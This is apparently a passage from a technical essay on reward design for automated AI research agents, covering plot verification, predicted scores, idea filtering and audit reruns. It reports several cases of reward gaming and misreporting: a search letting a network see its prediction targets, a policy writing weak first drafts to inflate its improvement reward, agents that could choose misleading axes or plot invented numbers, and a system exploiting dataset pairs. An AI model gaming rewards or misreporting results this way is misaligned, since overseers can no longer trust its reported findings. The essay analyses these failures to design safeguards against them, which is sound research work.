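| People (80 examples) | 87.9 | 89.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

The models received both the tables and the figures as images, so input format does not explain the gap between them. Reading a value from a printed cell seems to be easier for the models than working out which curve is which and how high it goes. The people in the study had no such difficulty with figures.

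o4-mini's accuracy also varied with the type of alteration. Across the validation and test sets combined, it labelled both versions correctly for 63% of flipped graphs and 61% of swapped legends. It did so for 50% of swapped category labels, 47% of graphs exchanged with others from the same paper, and 51% of other changes, such as altered bar heights and invented data points. The ranking is rough because two of these groups contain only 36 and 19 pairs.

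In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) reported newer models' results from a shared task based on the same dataset. They scored the models on the development set and gave them each table's underlying data as text along with the image.

| Model | Accuracy, tables | Accuracy, figures | Pair accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1% | 85.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 83.0% | 69.9% |
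| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 67.6% |

Figures were harder for every model, but the gap has almost closed for the best ones. Claude Fable 5 still mislabelled at least one version in about a quarter of the pairs. The remaining errors also tend towards approval. When a combination of three models gave both versions of the evidence the same label, that label was "supported" 65 times and "refuted" 31 times.

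The team's official test scores were far higher, at 98.2% to 98.4% pair accuracy, because its system exploited the design of the dataset. The system matched each pair of examples that shared a claim, then labelled the more convincing one supported and the other refuted. A research loop can't do this because it has only one plot of each result and no altered copy to compare it with, so the 74.4% is the better guide.

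The best entries' official scores were almost the same with the table data (98.4%) as with images alone (98.2%), a difference of one pair in 436. This is not a controlled comparison, and scores so close to the maximum left little room for the data to improve them.

Swapped legends and category labels were still the hardest cases. In one pair, swapping two names in the legend changed only 0.3% of the pixels. Bao and colleagues argue that no model could detect such a swap from the image, because the altered chart is coherent. That seems too strong for this task, where a model only has to notice that the claim contradicts the chart, not that the chart was altered. Their system got 89% of the legend swaps right.

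Their argument does apply when one agent writes both the plot and the claim. If the agent swaps the labels of two curves and then describes the mislabelled plot, the claim matches the image, and nobody can find the error from the image alone.

### When the agent draws the plot

A plot is independent evidence only if it can differ from the agent's account when that account is wrong. Plots often fail this test when the agent wrote the plotting code. The script might load the wrong file, leave out a bad seed or plot numbers that no experiment produced, and a curve drawn from such numbers looks like any other. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which compares papers written by agents with their code, lists results hard-coded into scripts as one type of mismatch.

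The AI Scientist-v2 partly addresses this with instructions. The language model that writes the script for the final figures is instructed to load the saved arrays and not to invent data. But it may also copy single values from written summaries. The vision-language model that reviews the figures receives the image, the caption and passages from the paper, but not the arrays. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such systems seldom confirm that a figure matches its data.

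An agent can also mislead a VLM with correct data. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on faithful and misleading charts of the same data. Even advanced models were highly vulnerable, particularly to altered axes. In ASI-Arch, for example, DeltaNet's loss of 4.5749 and Gated DeltaNet's loss of 4.5678 differ by more than a third of the plot's height on an axis from 4.56 to 4.58, but by about 0.14% of it on an axis from 0 to 5. A policy that is rewarded based on a VLM's verdict could learn to choose the narrower axis without reporting a false number.

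### Redrawing the plot from the raw arrays

A research loop can take the drawing out of the agent's hands:

1. The loop's own software records the results of every run, including the baseline and all seeds, under labels that the agent can't change.
2. Fixed code draws the plots from these arrays, with the same rules for axes, colours and legends every time.
3. A VLM describes the plot, gives its verdict, and reads off the values on which the verdict depends, such as the loss at the step where a run starts to diverge.
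4. Code looks up those values in the arrays and withholds the reward if the VLM misread them.

The second step prevents misleading axes, missing seeds and swapped labels. The fourth catches a VLM that describes something the plot doesn't show. Neither helps if the agent's training code produced false values.

No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure as part of a reward, though some have built or tested parts of it. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research system in which code checks, before an experiment can end, that the figures match the raw record of the run. The best evidence on comparing values read from images with stored data comes from *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had sixteen models read 1,119 values from figures in biology preprints and compared the answers with data that the preprints' authors had released.

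The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Models often rounded to the nearest labelled tick. In one chart, a bar reached 4.99 but the highest axis label was 4, and eight of the sixteen models answered 4. Models also often misread logarithmic axes. These scores probably overstate accuracy on ordinary plots, because the researchers chose clear, uncrowded targets and discarded questions where an agent's reading was far from the stored value.

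Such readings are too coarse for many machine learning results. The attention gate's 4.41 is 3.5% below the baseline's 4.57, so a VLM could misread both values by less than 2% and still put them in the wrong order. Comparing its readings with the arrays would catch large mistakes, such as confusing two curves that are far apart, but could not confirm a small improvement.

It therefore makes sense to let the VLM look for unusual shapes and let code do the measuring. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. When they gave a coding agent the source tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.4% and its cost fell by 72%. Comparing figures with their source data can also reveal discrepancies, such as those the researchers found in eight published figures while checking the questions by hand.

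Code can sometimes recover the values from figures the agent has already drawn, without a VLM. Vector files, including many PDFs, store the coordinates of every point and line. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that converts these coordinates into data values accurate to three or four significant figures, enough to tell 4.41 from 4.57 on a sensible axis. The program then redraws the figure from the recovered values to check that the markers, lines and ticks match.

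Sun and Xiao tested the program on published figures, not in a research loop. The confirmation doesn't cover text in a figure, so a plot with two swapped legend entries would still pass unless other code compared the labels with the original runs.

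## Choosing how much of the reward the diagnosis should decide

Checks against numbers and plots remove some wrong diagnoses, but the designer of a research loop still has to decide how much of the reward should depend on the diagnoses that pass. The judge's score makes up a third of the fitness in ASI-Arch and all of it in MADE. Other systems keep the model's opinion out of the score, or use it only to run fewer experiments. The table compares four such designs.

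| Design | What it needs | Cost per idea | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score only | A sound metric and code that runs | One experiment | Safe ideas crowd out ambitious ones, and the policy can game the metric |
| Measured score, with the diagnosis as advice | The same, plus a model that reads results | One experiment and one reading | Wrong advice wastes later experiments |
| Predicted score | A predictor, and some real runs to correct it | One prediction, plus an experiment for about one idea in ten | The policy finds programs that the predictor overrates |
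| Filter before execution | A model that can rank untested ideas | One reading, plus an experiment for each idea that passes | Good ideas disappear without a test |

### Measured scores only

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a loop in which no model's opinion enters the reward. A language model proposes ideas in plain words, another call turns each idea into changes to a program, and a cluster of GPUs runs the program and returns its score. They tried this on two problems:

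- In the nanoGPT environment, the idea should improve the training of a small language model, which gets 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward is 1 divided by the validation loss.
- In the GRPO environment, the idea should improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics. The reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches during training.

Evolutionary search did fairly well. In each round, the model combined earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, the best mathematics accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The time needed to train the small language model to a target loss fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5, the search also beat generating the same number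 of ideas without feedback, so the model was using the scores. Luck probably raised the 69.4% figure, because it is the highest of 500 results, each already the peak of a training run.

Reinforcement learning was less successful. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the same rewards, and the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. On nanoGPT, proposals to either replace one normalisation layer with another or average the weights saved during training increased from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea, apparently because ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to crash.

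The reward formula may explain much of this. A program that crashes earns 0. The unchanged baseline, with a loss of 3.255, would earn 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318. Getting the code to run therefore adds about 27 times as much reward as improving from the baseline to that idea. If the idea's code crashed 4% of the time, it would earn less on average than the unchanged baseline.

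The rise in average reward may not reflect better ideas. If every working program only matched the baseline, increasing the share of working programs from 63% to 80% would account for the whole rise from 0.194 to 0.246. Si and colleagues describe this rise as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are 1 divided by the average rewards, which count every crash as zero.

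Crashes are also a noisy measure of an idea's quality, because they depend on which model writes the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. A policy trained with GPT-5 writing the code would learn to avoid ideas that GPT-5 can't implement, whether or not they are good. Si and colleagues tried showing the policy its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains and stopped these runs early. Other options would be to leave crashed programs out of the comparison, or to score only the difference from the baseline so that small improvements count for more.

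Si and colleagues also had to protect the metric, because during development the search several times changed the attention layer in a way that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict. They froze the evaluation settings and made the network predict one word at a time in the final test. In the mathematics environment, they kept the scoring code in a file that the program writing the experiments could not change.

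A round of nanoGPT training used 1,024 GPUs at once, so 68 rounds would take about 29,000 GPU-hours if every program used its full 25 minutes.

### A measured score with the diagnosis as advice

A bug and a bad idea can both produce a score of zero, and a model that reads the log can often tell which was the cause. A research loop can pass this diagnosis to the policy but still rank methods by the measured score alone. A wrong diagnosis can then waste experiments, but it can't make a bad method rank first.

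*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras et al., 2026) uses this separation to design parts of computer processors, such as the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need next. A language model rewrites the design, a simulator runs it, and a formula turns the measurements into a score. The model also receives counts such as cache misses, which help explain why a design got better or worse but need not affect the ranking. These counts come straight from the simulator, so no judge can misreport them, although the model can still misinterpret them when it writes the next design.

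The search also rejects designs that exceed a limit on chip area or power, because it could otherwise gain speed by adding hardware. On a single core, programs ran 4.9% faster with the best new first-level cache prefetcher than with the strongest published design tested. The tests included workloads that the search never used, and results on those are better evidence than the score it optimised.

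Keeping advice out of the reward helps much less if the reward is also a model's judgment. In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to improve research ideas over several drafts. One language model comments on each draft, and another scores how close the drafts are to an idea from a published paper, without any experiment being run. Fan and colleagues argue that the trained model can't raise its score by imitating the comments, because the comments never enter the reward.

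The policy found another way to raise its score. Its reward is the sum of the improvements between drafts,

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s(y_k)-s(y_{k-1})\right]=s(y_K)-s(y_0),$$

where $y_k$ is draft $k$ and $s$ is its score. The second equality holds if the scorer gives a draft the same score each time it reads it. A policy can therefore gain by writing a worse first draft. Early in training, extremely short first drafts did produce larger apparent improvements, and later the drafts grew longer and longer. Fan and colleagues had to penalise ideas with fewer than 3,000 or more than 5,000 characters.

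The separation may also be incomplete. The published instructions for the commenting model include a place for the "ground truth" idea, so its comments could give the policy hints about the answer given to the scorer. Fan and colleagues compare the trained model with other models, but not with a version in which the comments affect the reward, so their results don't show what the separation achieved.

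Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FARL*, go further by testing the advice. Their system designs the training setup for simulated robots and simple games, including what the agent observes, how its training rewards it, and which learning algorithm it uses. A fixed evaluator, such as the distance a robot walks, scores every design. Diagnosis then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the training statistics and recorded behaviour and proposes a reason for the failure.
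2. It predicts which behaviour a particular change should improve.
3. The system trains agents with and without the change and checks that the intended programs actually ran. It can keep everything else fixed to test one explanation.
4. It records the result and the conditions of the test, even when the prediction was wrong.

In one task, a robot hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand often lifted the ball but failed to carry it. The model suggested simplifying the hand's description of the scene, so the system removed seven of the 111 inputs. The hand then carried the ball in 38.44% of attempts, down from 60.11% with all 111, so the prediction failed. FARL recorded this but kept both versions. After a change to the training settings, their final success rates were 90.89% and 97.11%.

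Keeping both was sensible, because the failed prediction was weak evidence against the simpler version. Just before this test, the 111-input version's success rate had a standard deviation of about 51 percentage points across training runs. With that much variation and three runs per version, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 42 points, nearly twice the observed gap. Even if a loop requires diagnoses to include predictions, it still has to run enough tests to tell a wrong prediction from bad luck.

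FARL's ablation doesn't isolate the diagnosis. One reduced version of the system got only basic feedback, losing both the detailed evidence and the memory of earlier experiments, so their effects can't be separated. It failed every attempt at a game about finding a key and opening a door, while the full system's chosen design succeeded every time. In a walking task, its robot moved 0.10 metres backwards on average, while the full system's moved 273 metres forwards. These gaps are large, but the comparison was with designs that an earlier full search had already selected. MADE's rerun without written criticism separates advice from scoring more cleanly, though a judge provided the score in that case.

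### Predicting the score instead of running the experiment

If running experiments for every idea takes too much compute, a model can predict their results. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used such predictions to train the data-science agents described earlier, and did real runs for about 10% of groups to correct the predictions. Training took 286 GPU-hours for the smaller agent and 349 for the larger, compared with 883 and 1,174 when every program ran.

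The predictions contain both bias and random noise, and each gets its own correction.

To correct the bias, the system collects pairs of predicted and real scores and fits a curve that converts one into the other. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really score 0.6 on average, it replaces 0.8 with 0.6. The curve is not allowed to go down as the predicted score goes up, so it can stretch or compress the differences between programs, or make two scores equal, but it can't reverse their order. If the predictor consistently scores a bad kind of program above a good one, the correction can at best give them equal scores. The real runs rank the two correctly, but they cover only a tenth of the groups.

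To reduce the effect of the noise, the system gives more weight to groups with real scores. Each of them counts

$$\rho=1+\frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

times as much as a group with predicted scores. Here $\hat\eta^2$ is the average squared error that remains after the bias correction, and $\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}$ is its value at the end of a warm-up period. If the predictions get worse during training, real results automatically count for more.

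The formula responds to changes in the error rather than to its size, so $\rho$ is always 2 at the end of the warm-up, whether the predictor is excellent or useless. Yang and colleagues give theoretical and empirical reasons for this starting value. They also argue that the system falls back on real runs when results are unpredictable, which seems too optimistic. With 10% of groups run for real, those groups have 18% of the total weight when $\rho=2$. Their share reaches half only when the squared error is eight times its starting value, which can't happen if the predictor was already bad at the start.

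In theory, the corrections also remove the limit that bias places on learning. The $B^2$ term in the error bound, where $B$ is again the largest bias, now shrinks as training continues, because it becomes proportional to

$$\frac{B^2}{1+T/T_0},$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $T_0$ measures how quickly the system learns the correction. The result depends on conditions that may not hold in practice, and a bias that puts programs in the wrong order is the obvious difficulty.

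An ablation supports both corrections. Every version in the table except the last used the same mixture of predicted and real scores. The figures are average percentile positions on competition leaderboards.

| Version | 4B agent | 9B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Extra weight for real runs | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Bias correction | 15.7 | 19.4 |
| Both | 16.4 | 21.6 |
| Real scores for every program | 15.2 | 18.8 |

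Predictions alone had reached 12.9 and 16.1, so simply adding 10% real runs helped very little. The real runs were far more useful for correcting the other 90%. The small lead over training with real scores is less certain, because each figure averages eight attempts per task and doesn't show how much retraining the agent would change the result.

A loop that rewards diagnoses could apply this approach by running a longer or repeated version of one experiment in ten and using the results to correct the judge's scores for the rest.

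### Filtering ideas before execution

A model can also choose which ideas to test, while the experiments alone determine the reward. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a filter passes 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. The loop then runs 44 experiments for every 100 ideas, and 18% of them test a good idea, compared with 10% without the filter. It needs about 5.5 experiments per success, down from 10, but it also loses one good idea in five, and nobody notices because the rejected ideas are never tested.

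Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested this kind of selection on hypotheses whose truth they could look up in two tables. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of every network in a small family of designs, and HPOBench is a similar table for the settings of a simple network. A hypothesis might be that a certain operation helps less when another connection is missing. On NAS-Bench-201, only 198 of the 1,740 possible hypotheses (11%) are true.

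In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 either wrote ten hypotheses directly or wrote 30 and selected ten in a separate call. The selection rule asked for hypotheses that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to consider less than 50% likely. Yang and Shi then compared the results with the opinions of a panel of other models:

$$R=\sum_h (T_h-\pi_h),$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ is true and 0 if not, and $\pi_h$ is the probability the panel gave it, after a correction for the panel's general errors. The table shows the average set of ten hypotheses, with the panel's expectation worked out from the other two figures.

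| Method | True | Panel expected | Excess, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten directly | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Write 30, keep the ten most likely | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Write 30, keep ten by the rule | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The rule raised the excess by 1.77, but the share of true hypotheses rose by only four points. Most of the gain came from choosing hypotheses that the panel thought less likely but that were true about as often as the obvious ones. That is useful for research, where a result everyone expects is worth less, but it would do little to reduce failed experiments.

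Yang and Shi had specified this comparison in advance, and the gain held up in fresh runs. But it depends on a few recurring hypotheses. The 240 hypotheses from 24 runs included only 93 different ones, and removing the ten that mattered most eliminated the gain over the original direct runs. An interval that allows for this repetition runs from 0.38 to 3.30. The model also doesn't seem to follow the rule as written. When asked separately, it gave 27% of the hypotheses it had kept and 45% of those it had dropped a probability of at least 55%. When Yang and Shi applied the rule to hypotheses from a GPT model, it helped on one table but not the other.

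The same study shows what can happen when a model's judgment is optimised for instead of used as a filter. Yang and Shi let an optimiser rewrite the instructions for generating hypotheses to raise a language model's ratings of their novelty and quality. The resulting instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", but those kinds were true most often. For Claude Opus 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, the judge's rating rose from 8.25 to 8.88 out of 20, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 87% to 28%. Across three models and both tables, that share fell by between 46% and 68% of its original value. This was a single optimisation run, so other runs might do less damage.

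Open-ended ideas are much harder to judge than claims about a table. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, written either by a human expert or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each project took about 100 hours on average. Human reviewers had rated the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

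| | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| 19 human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

After execution, ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on every measure that both rounds of review used. The AI ideas ended up with lower ratings, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. Ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is a bigger problem for a filter. A filter that kept the highest-rated ideas would then do little better than choosing at random, and it would also have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that disappeared once the ideas were executed.

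The reviewers were people, so the study doesn't directly measure how well a language model would filter, and the ideas came from a model that is now old. The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of prediction. Yang and Shi's hypotheses concern small, public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, and the strongest models could tell true claims from false ones quite well before any experiment. A new research idea gives a reviewer much less information to judge by, and its success depends on many details that appear only during the work. A filter is therefore most useful for narrow questions on familiar topics. Running a random sample of the rejected ideas would show how many good ones the filter discards.

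### Auditing by random repetition

A loop that uses a judge's verdicts needs to know how often they are wrong, and the answer changes as the policy learns. Repeating a random sample of experiments gives an up-to-date estimate. Suppose a program draws 50 of the wins that the judge has announced and reruns each with new random seeds next to the baseline. If 10 of them fail to beat the baseline again, the estimated share of false wins is 20%, with a 95% interval of

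$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{50}}\approx0.20\pm0.11,$$

or about 9% to 31%. Halving the width of the interval would take 200 reruns.

The program has to draw the sample at random, after the judge has given its verdicts. Rerunning the most suspicious wins would find more errors per experiment but would not show how common errors are. The agent also shouldn't be able to tell which experiments the program will repeat.

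The 20% is correct only if a rerun always gives the right answer. A method that is no better than the baseline still beats it about half the time in a single comparison, while a method with a small real gain sometimes loses. If a false win passes the rerun with probability $a$ and a real one with probability $b$, and a share $f$ of the reruns fail, the share of false wins is

$$\phi=\frac{f-(1-b)}{b-a}.$$

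The same 10 failures in 50 can therefore mean very different things.

| Rerun | False wins that pass | Real wins that pass | Estimated share of false wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| One comparison, large real gains | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Strict test that often misses small gains | 5% | 80% | 0% |

Using several seeds per rerun brings the test closer to the first row. This takes more compute, though many reruns can share the same baseline runs.

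The loop can then use the estimate to set the weight of the diagnosis. Suppose it also repeats some of the experiments that the judge rejected and finds that 10% of them are real improvements. Since 80% of approved experiments are real improvements, the loop can give a reward of 0.8 for approval and 0.1 for rejection, instead of 1 and 0. The judge's decision then changes the reward by 0.7. If a later audit finds that 60% of wins are false, the reward for approval falls to 0.4 and the judge's decision changes the reward by only 0.3. When the loop adds this reward to a measured score, the measured score then has more influence on the ranking. A cautious designer could use the upper end of the interval for the first estimate, 31% false wins, which would reduce the difference of 0.7 to 0.59.

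This works only if the reward has another component. If the verdict is the whole reward, group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation cancels the change, just as it cancels a correction for known error rates. Researchers can then use the audit for other decisions, such as how many experiments the loop repeats before it assigns a reward, or when to stop training.

One overall estimate can also hide which kinds of method fool the judge most. Splitting 50 reruns among five kinds leaves ten for each, and two failures in ten are compatible with a false share from almost zero to about 45%. It makes sense to collect audit results over time and rerun more of whatever the policy has recently started to propose.

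Taking back the reward for wins that fail an audit would discourage the policy from producing them, but when audits are rare, the penalty has to be large. If the loop repeats 5% of wins and every false win it repeats fails, a false win that earns 1 when unaudited still has a positive expected reward unless the penalty for failing is at least 19. A penalty that large would also punish real wins that fail a rerun by chance, so using the audit to adjust the weight of the diagnosis's verdict seems safer.

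Rerunning an experiment can expose a lucky result, but not an error that occurs in every run. A network that has access to the words it should predict, as in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT environment, will beat the baseline every time, and so will a method whose baseline has a faulty learning rate. Having the judge commit to its own interpretation of the logs before it sees the agent's claim doesn't help if the logs come from an invalid experiment.

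Yang and Shi made such an error themselves. Their first measure of surprising truths asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher, and treated the remaining probability as belief that it was lower, even though "no difference" was also possible. As a result, true claims about lower effects never counted as surprising. Three preplanned rounds of tests on fresh runs supported the conclusion that running cheap experiments first helped Claude models find surprising truths. An outside audit then found the flaw in the panel's question, and the gain disappeared when Yang and Shi asked about all three outcomes.
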